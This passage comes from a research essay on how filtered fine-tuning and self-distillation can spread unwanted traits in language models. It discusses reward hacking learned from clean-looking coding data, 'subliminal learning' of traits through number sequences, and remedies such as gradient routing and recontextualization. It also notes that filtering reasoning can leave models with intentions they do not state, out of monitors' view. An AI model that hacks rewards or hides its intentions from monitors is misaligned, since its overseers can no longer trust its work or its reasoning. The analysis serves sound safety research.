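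This explains why the reasoning became more common, but not why the hacks did. A model that fit the 146 clean responses perfectly would not hack on those problems. The model probably learned the style of reasoning more readily than the habit of finishing it without a hack. Suppose half of such reasoning used to end in a hack, and training reduced this to 40%. The hacking rate would still rise from 5% to 13%, because the reasoning is now about three times as common. If the model had already reasoned this way 80% of the time, its hacking rate would instead have fallen from 40% to 13%.

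Results on other models fit this account. Training on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high rates. In every case, the model still hacked more than a version trained with the special instruction left in place.

One commenter on the post suggested that filtering had selected problems on which hacking was unnatural, so that talking about it was the most hack-like behaviour available. Drawing ten samples per problem reduces this effect but does not rule it out. Another pointed out that the post's most striking comparison was uneven. Clean data produced nearly as much hacking as a dataset made up entirely of hacks, but the model trained on hacks had seen the instruction to special-case during training, so it could learn to hack only when given that instruction. Several commenters asked for a run on the answers without the reasoning.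 The researchers agreed that this would be valuable, and without it the role of the reasoning is plausible but unproven.

Alex Turner, who mentored the project, sees the result as evidence that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A commenter distinguished between reinforcing a line of written reasoning and reinforcing the internal process that produced the words. The experiment tests only the reinforcement of written reasoning, and imitation is enough to explain that, because the fine-tuning loss covers every token of the reasoning.

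STaR's hints create the same mismatch between prompts, and so does any pipeline that uses an elaborate system prompt to collect good responses and then trains on them without that prompt.

### Traits carried by unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They then filtered out any output containing anything except properly formatted numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining sequences sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal.

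The covariance rule is silent about this. On a number prompt, no response mentions cats, so the trait score is always zero and so is its covariance with acceptance. The change appears on a different prompt, and the EM theory treats prompts separately. To first order, a gradient step of size η on response y to prompt x changes the probability of response w to another prompt z by

Δ log π_θ(w | z) ≈ η ∇ log π_θ(w | z) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

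This product depends on how the network shares its parameters between number sequences and favourite animals. Nothing about the filter determines it.

The formula suggests that the effect should be weaker when a model learns from its own samples. The average of ∇ log π_θ(y | x) over those samples is zero, so without a filter, training on them does not, on average, move the model's behavior on other prompts in any direction. With a filter, the average update is in the direction that raises the pass rate. A teacher with different habits also moves the student towards those habits, and the cat-loving system prompt has this effect even when teacher and student have the same weights. The risk therefore seems greatest in pipelines where one version of a model writes training data for another, as in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*.

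The severity of the risk remains unclear. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models with 10,000 number sequences per dataset. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The number of added weights depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and vanished when the team trained all the model's weights. It appeared in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

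The effect also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student was fine-tuned at rank 8 with a prompt that named ChatGPT as the assistant. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. In a student trained with the default prompt, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers switched off the added weights at the word "Qwen".

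Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. Their evidence supports this well for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public. Because the effect depends on context, tests can also miss it. The student trained under the ChatGPT prompt would have looked normal to anyone who tested it only under Qwen's prompt.

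Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain most of the results with clean coding data, because the effect also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the data, and the text itself contained discussion of passing tests. Subliminal learning may have contributed to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

### Remedies

**Scoring the trait** lets the filter measure it. Rejecting the shortcut in the four-answer example lowers the pass rate from 0.40 to 0.36 and gives a target of 83% A and 17% B. For policy gradients, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward. OpenAI tried rewarding good traits directly, using reinforcement learning on realistic situations that tested truthfulness, fairness, risk awareness and willingness to accept correction. This improved results on more than 80% of over 50 independent benchmarks, compared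 with a baseline that used the same computation.

A trait detector also makes errors. Suppose 4% of responses contain shortcuts and the detector catches nine in ten of them. The shortcuts it misses start at 0.4% of responses and rise to 1.1% after an exact round. Shortcuts are now less common overall, but all those left are of a kind the detector misses, and that kind is 2.7 times as common as before. Further rounds with the same detector will not remove them.

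*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports this failure in practice. When a monitor made systematic errors, neither discarding the responses it flagged nor penalizing them stopped models from learning to hack. The paper proposes training on the flagged responses but confining their updates to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. The main tests used reinforcement learning on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Another test, closer to filtered fine-tuning, trained Qwen3-32B on other models' transcripts that contained reward hacking, and the model did not learn to hack.

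**Filtering on reasoning as well as outcome** would address the clean-label experiment more directly. Azarbal predicted in the comments that halving the share of traces that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models, but these figures are guesses. Like any trait detector, the filter would miss some cases. If it rejects traces that state a bad intention, it still keeps traces where the model had the intention but did not state it, and the model learns to imitate them. Developers who want to monitor a model's reasoning later have more reason to be cautious, since the filter would make that reasoning less informative.

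**Changing the training prompt** can make the mismatch between prompts useful. Azarbal describes recontextualization, which samples responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and trains on them under a more tolerant one. This makes the first term of the extended rule negative. With the illustrative figures above, sampling without the special instruction and training with it would lower the rate of stated intentions to pass the tests from 51% to 10% under the tolerant prompt, before any filtering.

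The rule guarantees this change only under the tolerant prompt, so a lower rate under ordinary prompts depends on how the network generalizes. The guarantee on the pass rate also weakens, as it does whenever accepted responses come from another source. A developer can judge the outcome by the standard that *Steering RL Training* sets for remedies against reward hacking. The treated model must hack no more often than a model trained in an environment without the loophole, and must perform at least as well.
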